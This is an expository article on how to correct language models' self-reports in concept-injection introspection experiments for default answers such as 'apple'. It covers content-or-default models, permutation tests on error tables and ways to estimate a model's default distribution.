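# Correcting language models' self-reports for default answers

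## Self-reports, default answers and the problem of chance

In research on language models, a self-report is a statement that a model makes about its own internal state, such as which concept is active inside it or how confident it is in an answer. Researchers would like to rely on self-reports because asking a model takes far less work than analyzing its internals. But models answer questions about themselves fluently even when nothing inside them bears on the answer. For many kinds of questions, a model has a default answer that it tends to give regardless of its internal state. For example, a model asked what word is on its mind may reply "apple" most of the time.

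A model that always replies "apple" is right whenever the state really is "apple", but its report is worthless because it would have given the same answer if the state had been "volcano". Such a report is a confabulation, meaning that the model presents it as an observation of a state that did not produce it. Most confabulations are wrong, but some are right by chance, and a researcher who simply counts correct reports will include them. Correcting for them requires knowing the rate at which the model would have given that answer anyway.

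### Tokens, logits and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To pick the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit z then gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, and the process repeats. Even a one-word reply is therefore drawn from probabilities that cover the whole vocabulary. A default answer is a word that is among the most probable for reasons unrelated to the state the model is asked about.

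The model computes the logits by passing each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts. Adding an arrow for "bread" to the activations makes the output more likely to be about bread. Researchers call an arrow used this way a steering vector.

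Adding a single vector can greatly change how a model ranks its candidates for the next token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gives an example with the word "lightning" and two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron. Without an added vector, "lightning" ranked 18,967th for Mamba-3 and 25,338th for Nemotron. With a strong "lightning" vector added, it ranked first in both. The experimenters had already written the opening of the reply, including the claim to have detected something, so the example concerns only the naming of the concept. Because "lightning" is not a default answer here, its rise to first place is easy to attribute to the vector. A first-place ranking for "apple" would be harder to attribute, since a model may give that answer by default.

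### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used steering to test self-reports. The work was done at Anthropic on its own Claude models and first appeared online in 2025. In its main method, concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector for a known concept to the model's activations, then asks the model what it notices.

To make a vector for each of 50 words (dust, satellites, trumpets, origami and so on), Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activations at the last token before the model's reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 baseline words in the same request. This removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to the word.

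The injection itself is an addition. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, who repeated the experiment on two large open models, write it as

h′ = h + αv

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer, v for the concept vector and α for the strength. Lindsey tried layers spread evenly through each model's depth and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The vector went in just before the question and stayed in throughout the reply.

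In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, with the other half serving as controls. He then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. He uses the same text whichever concept he injects, and also when he injects nothing, so the prompt gives no clue to the right answer.

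Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, and name the injected concept or something close to it. It also had to claim detection before naming the concept or at the same time. This rules out replies in which the model could have noticed the concept by reading its own text, as a reader of the transcript could. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model first denied any injected thought, then used the word, and only then changed its answer to yes.

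A success therefore requires both detection, which is saying that something was injected, and identification, which is naming what it was. Later experimenters have measured the two separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines a detection rate, a joint rate for detecting and naming, and a "forced identification" rate, for which the researchers write the model's "yes" themselves and look only at the concept that follows. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which pairs injections with pictures, has the model fill in separate fields for what it sees, whether it detects an injection, and which word the injection was about.

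In Lindsey's 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released that year, succeeded on roughly 20% of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so 20% means about ten successes, with a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Picking the best of many combinations probably inflates the figure a little.

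Default answers could explain very little of that 20%, because "apple", one of the two most common words in one Claude variant's false alarms, is not among the 50 words that Lindsey injected. A model that answered "apple" on every trial would have scored zero. If "apple" had been on the list, the same model would have been correct on every trial where it was the injected word.

### What a report has to do to count

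Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a report introspective. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. And the report must draw on what Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation, a representation of the state *as* a state. He illustrates this last criterion with a model that fails it. Researchers stimulate whatever makes the model say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" because the stimulation has made that word more likely. The sentence is true, but the model had no representation of that fact before it produced the word.

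A model that always answers "apple" meets the accuracy criterion on an "apple" trial but fails the grounding criterion, because it would give the same answer whatever its internal state. Researchers can detect grounding only across trials, by changing that state while holding the text fixed and checking whether the answers change with it.

The fourth criterion is the hard one, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in a design with only normal and injected trials, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt alone to push the model towards a concept and left the activations unaltered. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic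 study of language model introspection*, reply that noticing an internally caused change is introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Correcting for default answers can establish that a report depends on the state beyond what chance would give, but not whether that dependence should be called introspection.

### Why it helps to know the target

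In a concept-injection experiment, the researcher knows which concept was injected on each trial (the target) and can check whether the model's reply matches it. If the researcher picks targets at random, independently of the model's habits, a default answer can match the target only by chance. The researcher can calculate the expected rate of these matches by using how often each concept is the target and how often the model gives it as a default answer.

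Some experiments fix the chance rate by design. In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, asked what word it was thinking about, and had a grader pick the closest match from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues injected a vector at one of ten positions in the text and asked which position it was. Guessing would again succeed 10% of the time, and their three models averaged between 44% and 66%. They also chose sets of tokens for which the model showed no strong preference among positions when nothing was injected. If the model favoured one position, guessing would still average 10% as long as every position was the target equally often, but that position would look easy to report and the other nine would look hard.

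Guessing has no fixed success rate, such as 10%, on an open question like "What is the thought about?" The rate depends on which words the model tends to produce and whether they are on the target list, so researchers have to measure it.

Self-reports are even harder to check when researchers haven't planted the state being reported. *Don't Ask* (2026) studies numerical ratings that models give of their own emotional states during conversations. These ratings have no known target, so the paper compares them with probes, which are simple classifiers or directions that read a property from the activations. Steering the state changed the rating, but the rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for some other concept than with the probe for the one in the question. Since probes are also imperfect measures, a mismatch could come from an error in either the rating or the probe.

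### People do this too

Psychologists encountered the same problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they mostly infer a plausible cause from theories shared across their culture, then report it as if they had observed it through introspection.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was meant to nudge them towards Tide. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students said that it was well known, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all the students could still recall them.

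Nisbett and Wilson corrected for default answers. If 20 of 100 students who have seen the pair say Tide, but ten would have said it anyway, the cue influenced about ten. Nobody can tell which ten, so a student who denies that the pair had any effect may well be right. When asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said they had been influenced. For each cue, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the cue had really influenced. This ratio would have been near 100% for every cue if the reports had tracked the influence, but it ranged from 0 to 244%.

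They also compared self-reports with the guesses of outside observers. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the application guessed the same effects from a one-line description of each fact. The two groups' answers correlated at .77 to .99. For intelligence, the readers' answers were very accurate, correlating at .94 with the true effects, and the observers' were slightly more accurate, at .98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations with the true effects ranged from −.31 to .14.

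Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' predictions from a general description. That rule has held up better than some of the evidence for it. Each of those correlations rests on only five facts. Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the same data found clear signs that the readers did have access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general.

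Researchers have run versions of the observer test on language models, and the models tend to do badly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. When the models were given the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at .24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with a model's behaviour about as well, at .28, and other models' predictions about *themselves* correlated with it better, at .35. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model reporting its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A different model, shown the same prompt and text, estimated the temperature equally well. Singh and colleagues used a simpler observer, a set of classifiers that saw only the input, and these matched the models at predicting labels that earlier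 experimenters had derived from the models' own activations.

In concept injection, the text is the same on every trial, so it doesn't help an observer identify the injected concept. The observer can only guess the sort of word that people or models tend to produce when asked for one. A model's default answers are guesses of this kind, so its reports have to score higher than those answers would by chance.

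### The content-or-default model

A very simple model captures the idea. On each trial, with probability r, the answer comes from the internal content and is therefore correct. Otherwise the answer is a draw from the default distribution q, which gives the probability of each possible answer when no internal content bears on the question. For target t and answer a,

P(a given t) = r · [a = t] + (1 − r) · q(a)

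where the square bracket equals 1 if the answer matches the target and 0 if it does not. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct given t) = r + (1 − r) · q(t)

Researchers want to know r, the content-reading rate. If r is 0.2 and the model's default answer is "apple" half of the time and "volcano" once in a thousand, the model will be right on 20.1% of "volcano" trials, which is close to r, but on 60% of "apple" trials. A researcher who tested only "apple" would therefore overstate r threefold.

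The correction makes two assumptions, and neither is quite true. The first is that a model reads an injected concept either fully or not at all. Lindsey's transcripts include a trial with "secrecy" in which the model offered "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", and one with "poetry" in which it wavered between language in general and poetry. These look like partial readings, but the correction doesn't allow for them, and a grader has to call each one a hit or a miss. The second assumption is that q is the same on every trial. But strong injections disrupt the whole reply, to the point of garbled text, so a model may fall back on a different word under a strong injection than it would without one.

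r is an average across concepts, so a value of 0.2 could mean that the model detects each concept a fifth of the time, or that it always detects a fifth of the concepts and never the rest. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and that it failed to detect some concepts at strengths that were ample for others.

A high r also does not amount to introspection. Here, an answer counts as coming from the content if the content produced it by any route, including the crude one in Lindsey's "love" example. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that if researchers add a "bread" direction in a late layer, it is no surprise that the model outputs the word "bread". Researchers can rule out the default distribution as the source of an answer without knowing what the source was.

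### Three things called a base rate

People who discuss this problem say "base rate" for at least three different quantities, and mixing them up leads to wrong corrections.

Sometimes they mean how often each target occurs. Nisbett and Wilson use this sense in an example borrowed from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people judge whether someone is a librarian from a character sketch and ignore how few librarians there are. In an injection experiment, the researcher sets this rate. The model that always answers "apple" scores 50% if half of the targets are "apple", but only 2% if "apple" is one of 50 equally common targets.

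Sometimes they mean how often the model gives each answer. This is easy to count, and tempting to use as q, but the two differ whenever r is above zero. With p(a) for the share of trials on which a is the target, the overall frequency of an answer is

r · p(a) + (1 − r) · q(a)

Suppose "bread" is the target on half of the trials, r is 0.2, and the model never says "bread" by default. It will still say "bread" on 10% of trials, and it will be correct each time. A researcher who mistook that 10% for the default rate would subtract real readings.

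Sometimes they mean the false positive rate, which is how often the model says "yes" when nothing was injected. This rate concerns detection and has no fixed connection with the model's favourite word. Lindsey saw no false positives in 100 control trials with the Claude models that Anthropic had released, but a model with no false positives could still answer "apple" every time it detected an injection and failed to identify it. A model can also have a high false positive rate without favouring any word. If it says "yes" on every trial and half the trials are injections, it gets the yes-or-no question right half of the time, whatever words it then names. Only trials with no injection can show that it says "yes" without cause.

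## Checking whether wrong answers follow a default

Before subtracting a default, a researcher can check whether the wrong answers follow one. Under the content-or-default model, every wrong name comes from the default distribution, so the wrong names should look much the same whichever concept the researcher injected. If the language model instead reads concepts partially, its wrong names should resemble the injected concept, such as "cake" for "sugar".

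### Three thousand apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) collected thousands of such mistakes in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, another version of the paper introduced above as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They used Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models that anyone can download. They added 771 common nouns that vary in concreteness and frequency to Lindsey's 50 words, for a total of 821 concepts.

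In Qwen they injected every concept at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials. In Llama they tried eight layers and nine strengths, but kept only strengths 7 to 10, because weaker injections produced few reports and the strongest garbled most replies. That left 26,272 trials. The injection began just before the words "Trial 1" and continued through the reply. When they injected nothing, neither model claimed to detect an injection.

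Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, judged whether each reply was coherent and whether it claimed detection. If a reply claimed detection, the grader marked the concept it named as correct, wrong or too vague to classify.

Qwen gave 4,733 coherent replies that claimed detection and named a specific wrong concept. Of these, 3,542 (74.8%) named "apple". "Dog" came second at 6.0%. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", but at only 21.3%, and "dog" came third at 5.0%. The word's frequency in English can't explain why "apple" was so common, since it makes up about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of subtitles. Neither "apple" nor "dog" is among the 821 concepts, so neither answer could match a target exactly.

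Lederman and Mahowald also found that wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words, and that Qwen (though not Llama) often says "apple" when simply asked to name a word. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify what it was, so it guesses. When it does name the right concept, they think this is because the injection keeps steering its output toward that concept.

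### Separating detection from naming

Three further experiments support this conclusion. Normally, the prompt contains the experimenter's explanation of the procedure, a scripted reply of "Ok." from the model, and then the question. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with the concept, so that on a "blood" trial the model appeared to have said "Blood." This helped both models name the concept but not detect the injection. When there was no injection, the added word never led either model to report one.

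A model can use text in the prompt to name an injected thought, even if that text does little to help it detect the injection. But the stray word also changes what the model would guess by default, since an unexplained "Blood." is an obvious guess for the injected thought. A sharper test would put one word in the prompt and inject another, then check which word the model names to see whether it relied on the text or the injection.

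In another experiment, on Qwen alone, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection barely changed. It was slightly lower than with continuous injection at some layers and slightly higher at layer 80 (3.6% against 2.4%). But mentions of the injected concept fell sharply at every tested layer from 50 to 90. At layers 20 to 40, mentions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little support to the claim at the early layers, where "apple" was most dominant. Some trace of a concept can also remain after the injection stops. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found this in a smaller Qwen model in *Latent Introspection*, though they accept that a trace can persist without the model recognising it.

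In the remaining experiment, Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen at layers 20 to 35 and counted how many words came before the named concept in each reply. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. They also had a grader read 2,915 replies from layer 35 a little at a time. The claim of detection tended to come first, often in the opening word, followed by wrong names and then correct ones.

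Their explanation is that the model falls back on "apple" early unless the injection is strong enough to override that default. If so, the injected content and the default answer compete within a single reply, and the timing of a late correct answer fits two possibilities. The model may have no access to the content and pick up the concept from its own drifting text, or it may have weak access and need thirty more words to overcome a strong default.

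### Testing an error table

The 74.8% figure is a total over all targets. To find out whether wrong answers depend on the target, a researcher has to break it down into a table with one row for each target and one column for each answer.

The content-or-default model predicts what the table should look like. On a trial with target t, the model gives a particular wrong answer a with probability (1 − r) · q(a), and gives some wrong answer or other with probability (1 − r) · (1 − q(t)). Dividing the first by the second gives

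P(a given t and wrong) = q(a) / (1 − q(t))

The content-reading rate r no longer appears in the prediction, so the prediction is the same whether a model reads a tenth of the concepts or half of them. It still holds if some concepts are easier to read than others.

Suppose a model's default answers are "apple" 60% of the time, "dog" 20%, "bread" 10% and assorted other words 10%, and that it never says "volcano" by default. Its wrong answers should then divide up like this:

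| Target | "apple" | "dog" | "bread" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "volcano" | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "dog" | 75% | impossible | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| "bread" | 67% | 22% | impossible | 11% |

The rows differ even though this model's wrong answers come only from its defaults. A wrong answer can't equal its target, so the cells on the diagonal, where the two would match, are empty, and the other answers in each row have larger shares. The ratio between two answers is the same in every row where both are possible. For example, "apple" is six times as common as "bread" on both "volcano" and "dog" trials.

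Statisticians call this pattern quasi-independence. *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) explains it as variables behaving as if they were independent, except that certain combinations can't occur. An ordinary test of independence doesn't know that the diagonal has to be empty, and may treat the gap as evidence that answers follow the targets. A permutation test can allow for it:

1. Take every reply that claims detection and names a specific concept other than the target. Record the word itself, and merge only plurals and spelling variants.
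2. Pick two of these trials at random and exchange their answers, unless that would give either trial its own target as an answer. Repeat until the answers are thoroughly mixed, then save the table. This keeps the number of errors for each target and the total for each answer exactly as they were.
3. Make several thousand shuffled tables in this way. The average count in each cell is the count to expect if answers ignore targets.
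4. Measure how far the real table is from those expected counts, for instance by adding up (observed − expected)² / expected over all possible cells. Do the same for each shuffled table.
5. If k of N shuffled tables are at least as far from the expected counts as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (N + 1).

Swapping answers between two trials at a time can miss some valid arrangements. Suppose there are three errors, with "bread" given for "dog", "volcano" for "bread" and "dog" for "volcano". Any swap gives one of the trials its own target, although another valid arrangement exists. The shuffle should therefore also rotate answers among three trials at a time. A set of moves that can reach every permitted table is called a Markov basis. *A Markov Basis for Conditional Test of Common Diagonal Effect* (Hara, Takemura and Yoshida, 2008) derives one for a closely related test. *Exact tests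 to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* (2017) extends such tests to comparisons between several tables, which would help test whether two models share the same pattern of errors.

### Reporting the default, then removing it

A p-value shows whether answers depend on targets, but not how concentrated the answers are. For that, the researcher should report the share of the most common wrong answer and the entropy of all the wrong answers,

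H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is here the share of wrong answers that are a. Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero if every wrong answer is the same word, and about 9.7 if the answers are spread evenly over 821 words. Qwen's two largest shares are enough to place its entropy between about 1.4 and 2.9 bits, because no other word can be more common than "dog". That is about as much variety as a choice among three to seven equally common words. Wrong answers can't carry more information about the target than their own entropy, so a strong default leaves little room for content to show.

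The researcher should then delete the most common answer and run the test again. The second test is valid because, if the errors are quasi-independent, deleting a whole column doesn't change the ratios among the other answers. For Qwen, this leaves 1,191 errors, about 24% of which are "dog".

The second test can find effects that the first one misses. Suppose a model says "apple" 75% of the time by default and "cake" 0.1% of the time, and that injecting "sugar" raises the logit of "cake" by 3. This multiplies the weight of "cake" by exp(3), or about 20, but "cake" still rises to only 2% of answers, and "apple" still has 74%. Among answers other than "apple", "cake" rises from 0.4% to 7.5%, which is much easier to detect.

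It still takes a lot of data. Qwen's 1,191 remaining errors come to fewer than 1.5 per target, so most cells in the table would be empty and a non-significant result would mean very little. *SAT-sampling for statistical significance testing in sparse contingency tables* (2025) reports that its sampling method, which builds on software for solving logic problems, converges faster than Markov-basis methods on tables like this. But faster sampling doesn't add information. Sorting the targets into perhaps 50 groups (foods, animals, buildings and so on) would help more, because each group would have about 24 errors on average. The researcher can still shuffle one trial at a time and use the groups only when measuring the misfit.

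### Layers, strengths and "Trial 30"

The test assumes a single default distribution, but defaults can change with the conditions of the experiment. "Apple" made up more than 85% of Qwen's wrong answers at layers 20 to 35 with strengths 5 and 6, and a smaller share elsewhere. If the model detects "volcano" mostly at early layers and "justice" mostly at late ones, a table that pools all the layers will show more "apple" answers for "volcano", even if the model cannot identify either concept. Exchanging answers only between trials with the same layer and strength avoids this problem.

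Even the trial number in the prompt can cause a false report. The question in Lindsey's prompt begins with "Trial 1", and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* varies this number from 1 to 10 to get repeated samples. Its main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produced no false positives with these numbers. However, the researchers found that some numbers outside this range caused false reports, and that "Trial 30" reliably made the model report detecting "apples".

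The text alone produces both the claim of detection and the name "apple", so an injected concept isn't needed to explain those answers. If a researcher numbered trials consecutively and always injected the same concept on trial 30, "apple" would look like a response to that concept. The trial label should therefore stay the same on every trial, as it did for Lederman and Mahowald, or vary independently of the target. Because wording alone can produce a claim of detection, a false positive rate of zero applies only to the wording that the researchers tested.

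*Did I See It or Think It?* describes another way to get the same answer from Gemma 3 27B. The experimenters found a direction in the model's activations that separates trials where it leans towards "yes" from trials where it leans towards "no". When they added this direction under their standard prompt, the model reported an injection on 83% of trials without one, and the thoughts it named included "apple" and "happiness". Pushing a model to say "yes" seems to be enough to make it give its default answers.

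### Do default errors mean that detection is blind to content?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the mechanism were sensitive to content, wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept. This holds only if the model can read a concept partially. A model that reads half of the concepts perfectly and gets no information about the rest would make the same errors as one that never reads any, which is why r dropped out of the formula. The wrong answers show what the model does when it fails to read a concept, not whether its correct answers come from reading. The three experiments on detection and naming give more direct evidence on that question than the "apple" guesses do.

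The grading is a bigger problem. Lederman and Mahowald told Claude 3 Haiku to be very lenient, accepting anything "in the same semantic neighborhood" as the target and marking an answer wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. Under these instructions, "weather" counts as correct for "lightning", and "cold" counts as correct for "snow". A partial reading would produce near misses like these, but the instructions exclude them from the errors that are then checked for signs of partial reading. The wrong answers therefore had little to do with their targets partly because of how they were graded.

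*Did I See It or Think It?* gives an idea of how many answers this can affect. Its automatic grader sorted 2,569 distinct pairs of concept and answer into 236 that meant the same thing, 774 that were related and 1,559 that were unrelated. Strict grading would count the related pairs as wrong, making them a third of the 2,333 wrong pairs, while lenient grading would count them as correct. These are counts of distinct pairs, not trials, so they don't show how often the model gave related answers. Some pairs would also be related by chance, which the permutation test is designed to account for.

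A lenient grader can also mark a default answer correct just because it happens to be close to the concept. The 821 concepts include "fruit", "banana", "cherry" and "lemon", and a grader that follows its instructions should accept "apple" for all of them. These concepts are too few to change the totals much, but a researcher who looked only at fruits would think Qwen was unusually good at naming them.

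The best solution is to go back to the replies and count every answer other than the target word as an error. If only the grades are available, the researcher has to treat every cell that the grader would have accepted as impossible, including those off the diagonal. *State-Dependent Kernel Selection for Conditional Sampling of Graphs* (2018) describes a sampling method that can handle this, and gives an example with 14 fixed cells, four of them off the diagonal. This test would be valid, but it couldn't recover the near misses.

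Evidence from other models is mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that also takes images, fits the content-agnostic description well. In *Did I See It or Think It?* it reported 61% of concept injections and no injections on control trials, but it both detected the injection and gave the exact word on only 3.3% of trials. It gave the exact word more often, on 8.7% of trials, when the experimenters injected the same concepts and asked only for the first word that came to mind. However, it reported only 9% of injections of random vectors with the same relative strength, so it was not reacting to just any disturbance.

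Gemma 3 27B fits this explanation less well. When asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the injected word 3.3% of the time. When asked about injected thoughts, it detected the injection and named the exact word on 31.3% of trials. If correct names came only from the push of the injection, the question shouldn't make so much difference. One possible reply is that the first-word question has strong default answers of its own, which could outweigh the push.

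*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which studies the same model, reports that when the model detected an injection, it also named the concept correctly 46.9% of the time for concepts it seldom detected and 66.1% of the time for concepts it detected on at least 90% of trials. But the researchers found that detection and naming depend on largely separate parts of the model. When they reset the internal features that normally produce a "no" to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification, where the researchers write the "yes" themselves, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

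Having separate mechanisms for detection and naming doesn't make every model equally weak at naming. Gemma 3 27B uses different parts for the two tasks and can still often name what it detects, whereas Qwen3-235B at its early layers mostly answers "apple". The error table doesn't resolve Singh and colleagues' doubt about detection itself, because it includes only trials on which the model has already answered "yes".

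## Measuring the default distribution from the model itself

Once a researcher knows that wrong answers follow a default, the next step is to estimate q, the probability of each default answer. Correcting a hit rate requires accurate probabilities only for the words on the target list, since a default answer that is never a target can't produce an exact match.

There are five ways to estimate q, and they rest on different assumptions:

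| Estimate | What the researcher does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | Asks for any word, for example "Name a word" | The model has the same default whatever its reason for naming a word |
| Forced "yes" | Asks the real question, injects nothing, and writes the start of a reply that claims detection | Neither the injection nor the written opening changes the default |
| Random vector | Asks the real question while adding a meaningless vector as long as a concept vector | The random vector disturbs the model as a concept vector does, but favours no word |
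| Pooled wrong answers | Counts the wrong names from the real trials | The wrong names include no partial readings |
| Re-paired answers | Compares each answer with the target of another trial | Correct readings are spread over enough targets to add little to the matches |

### Neutral prompts

Lederman and Mahowald tried 80 short questions on Qwen3-235B with nothing injected, and compared its answers with Llama 3.1 405B's. They recorded the probability that the reply would begin with "apple", adding together the capitalised and lower-case forms. These are some of their results, with each model's likeliest first token:

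| Prompt | Qwen, "apple" | Qwen, likeliest | Llama, "apple" | Llama, likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a fruit. | over 99.8% | Apple | 1.6% | P |
| Name a word. | 96.9% | Apple | 0.01% | Cloud |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | Apple | under 0.01% | N |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | Apple | under 0.01% | Mountain |
| Say a word. | 21.3% | Hello | 0.01% | Cloud |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | But | under 0.01% | The |
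| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% | Sun | 0.5% | Space |
| What word are you thinking of? | under 0.01% | Hello | under 0.01% | I |

Qwen's default rate for "apple" would be 97% if measured with "Name a word" as the neutral prompt, but 2% with "Pick a random word". Nothing about the two prompts shows which is closer to the real question. Even adding "any word" to "Say a word" triples the rate.

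The prompt closest in meaning to the real question is probably "What word are you thinking of?", which gives the lowest figure. But that figure covers only the first token, which is informative only when the model answers with the bare word. Llama almost always begins its reply with "I", so it is presumably starting a sentence in which any word it names comes later. Similarly, Llama's most likely first token for "Name a fruit" is "P", which is probably the first piece of a longer word.

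Llama's default answer is harder to predict from neutral prompts. The model's probability for "apple" on these prompts rarely exceeds 2%, yet "apple" is its most common wrong answer when a concept is injected. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection itself may favour "apple", or that something other than ordinary word probability is responsible.

Another of their experiments suggests that injection can push Qwen towards fruit. They injected ten concepts, such as "editor" and "winner", while asking 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of these. For 17 of those 18, it said "yes" less than 3% of the time with an injection. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it said "yes" on 22.7% of trials, though none of the ten concepts was a fruit. Llama said "yes" to that question on only 0.7% of trials, so this doesn't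 explain Llama's "apple" answers. Qwen may also have leaned less strongly towards "no" on that question even without an injection.

### The real question with a written "yes"

In the forced-identification trials of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers begin the model's response with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". If they used this opening with nothing injected, any concept the model named would have to come from its defaults.

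Writing the "yes" for the model is useful because models seldom say it unprompted. Lederman and Mahowald's 80 control trials produced no names to count. They did measure the probability of "apple" after the real question with nothing injected, and found it was at most 0.014% at any layer. However, a reply to that question normally opens with some form of yes or no, so a low probability for a noun at that point is little evidence of what the model would name after a "yes".

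Some models do raise false alarms, and the words they name in them can be used to check the words that models name when forced to answer. Lindsey found many false alarms in some variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. In its false alarms, the Opus 4 variant named "apple" and "elephant" most often, but also "umbrella", "carousel", "water" and "chair".

Lindsey also tried a prompt that could supply default words without a written opening. It asked the model to say what the injected thought was about or, if it detected none, to talk about a concept of its choice. He wanted to know whether the model was claiming detection just so it could mention the concept. Opus 4.1's success rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials. The concepts a model chooses on control trials could be used to estimate q with a prompt worded almost like the original. But choosing a concept is a different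 task from reporting one, and Qwen's answers to "Name a word" and "Pick a random word" show that a small change of task can matter a lot.

### Random vectors

A forced "yes" leaves out the disturbance that an injection causes. A random vector can supply a disturbance without a concept. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, make one by drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and dividing the result by its own length:

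u = z / ‖z‖

To match the size of a concept vector v injected at strength α, a researcher would add α‖v‖u to the activations, where u is a random direction of length 1. A single random direction may happen to make some word more likely, so the researcher should draw a new one for each trial.

Vectors of equal length can have very unequal effects. Opus 4.1 detected none of Lindsey's random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The concepts it named showed no clear pattern, but nine answers are too few to estimate a distribution. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random ones of the same length, the average rise in the probability of "yes" dropped from 21.1 percentage points to 0.24. In the ten-position test by Zou and colleagues, the models located random directions less often than chance.

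Models can detect random vectors if the vectors are strong enough. Rubin and colleagues showed OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked the model which one. Half of the vectors represented concepts and half were random. The model chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the vectors were injected at the first layer and were four times the typical length of its own activations. Even if it got every concept trial right, it must have got at least 79% of the random trials right.

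Matching random vectors to concept vectors by their effect would therefore be better, for instance by choosing a strength for the random vectors at which the model reports detection as often as it does with concept vectors. Adding the written "yes" would then produce a name on every trial. However, a random vector strong enough to be detected may also garble the reply.

### Pooled wrong answers

The real trials already use the right question and the right disturbance. Under the content-or-default model, their wrong answers are a large sample from the default distribution q. The sample is slightly biased because it leaves out defaults that match the target, which count as correct.

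The size of the bias is easy to work out. Let p(c) be the share of trials on which c is the target. The model can give c as a wrong answer only on the other trials, which make up 1 − p(c) of the total. On those trials it does so with probability (1 − r) · q(c). The frequency of c as a wrong answer, across all trials, is therefore

(1 − r) · (1 − p(c)) · q(c)

Converting the frequencies into shares again cancels the factor 1 − r. If every possible answer is the target equally often, 1 − p(c) cancels too, and the shares of the wrong answers equal q exactly. If some answers are the target more often than others, each q(c) is still multiplied by 1 − p(c), where p(c) is the fraction of trials with c as the target. Dividing each word's count by 1 − p(c) before calculating the shares corrects for this.

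The model in the previous section's error table defaults to "apple" 60% of the time, "dog" 20%, "bread" 10% and other words 10%. If "dog" is now the target on half of the trials, and the model never gives any of the other targets by default, half of its "dog" defaults will count as correct. "Dog" will then make up only 11% of the wrong answers, and "apple" will rise to 67%. Doubling the count of wrong "dog" answers restores the original distribution.

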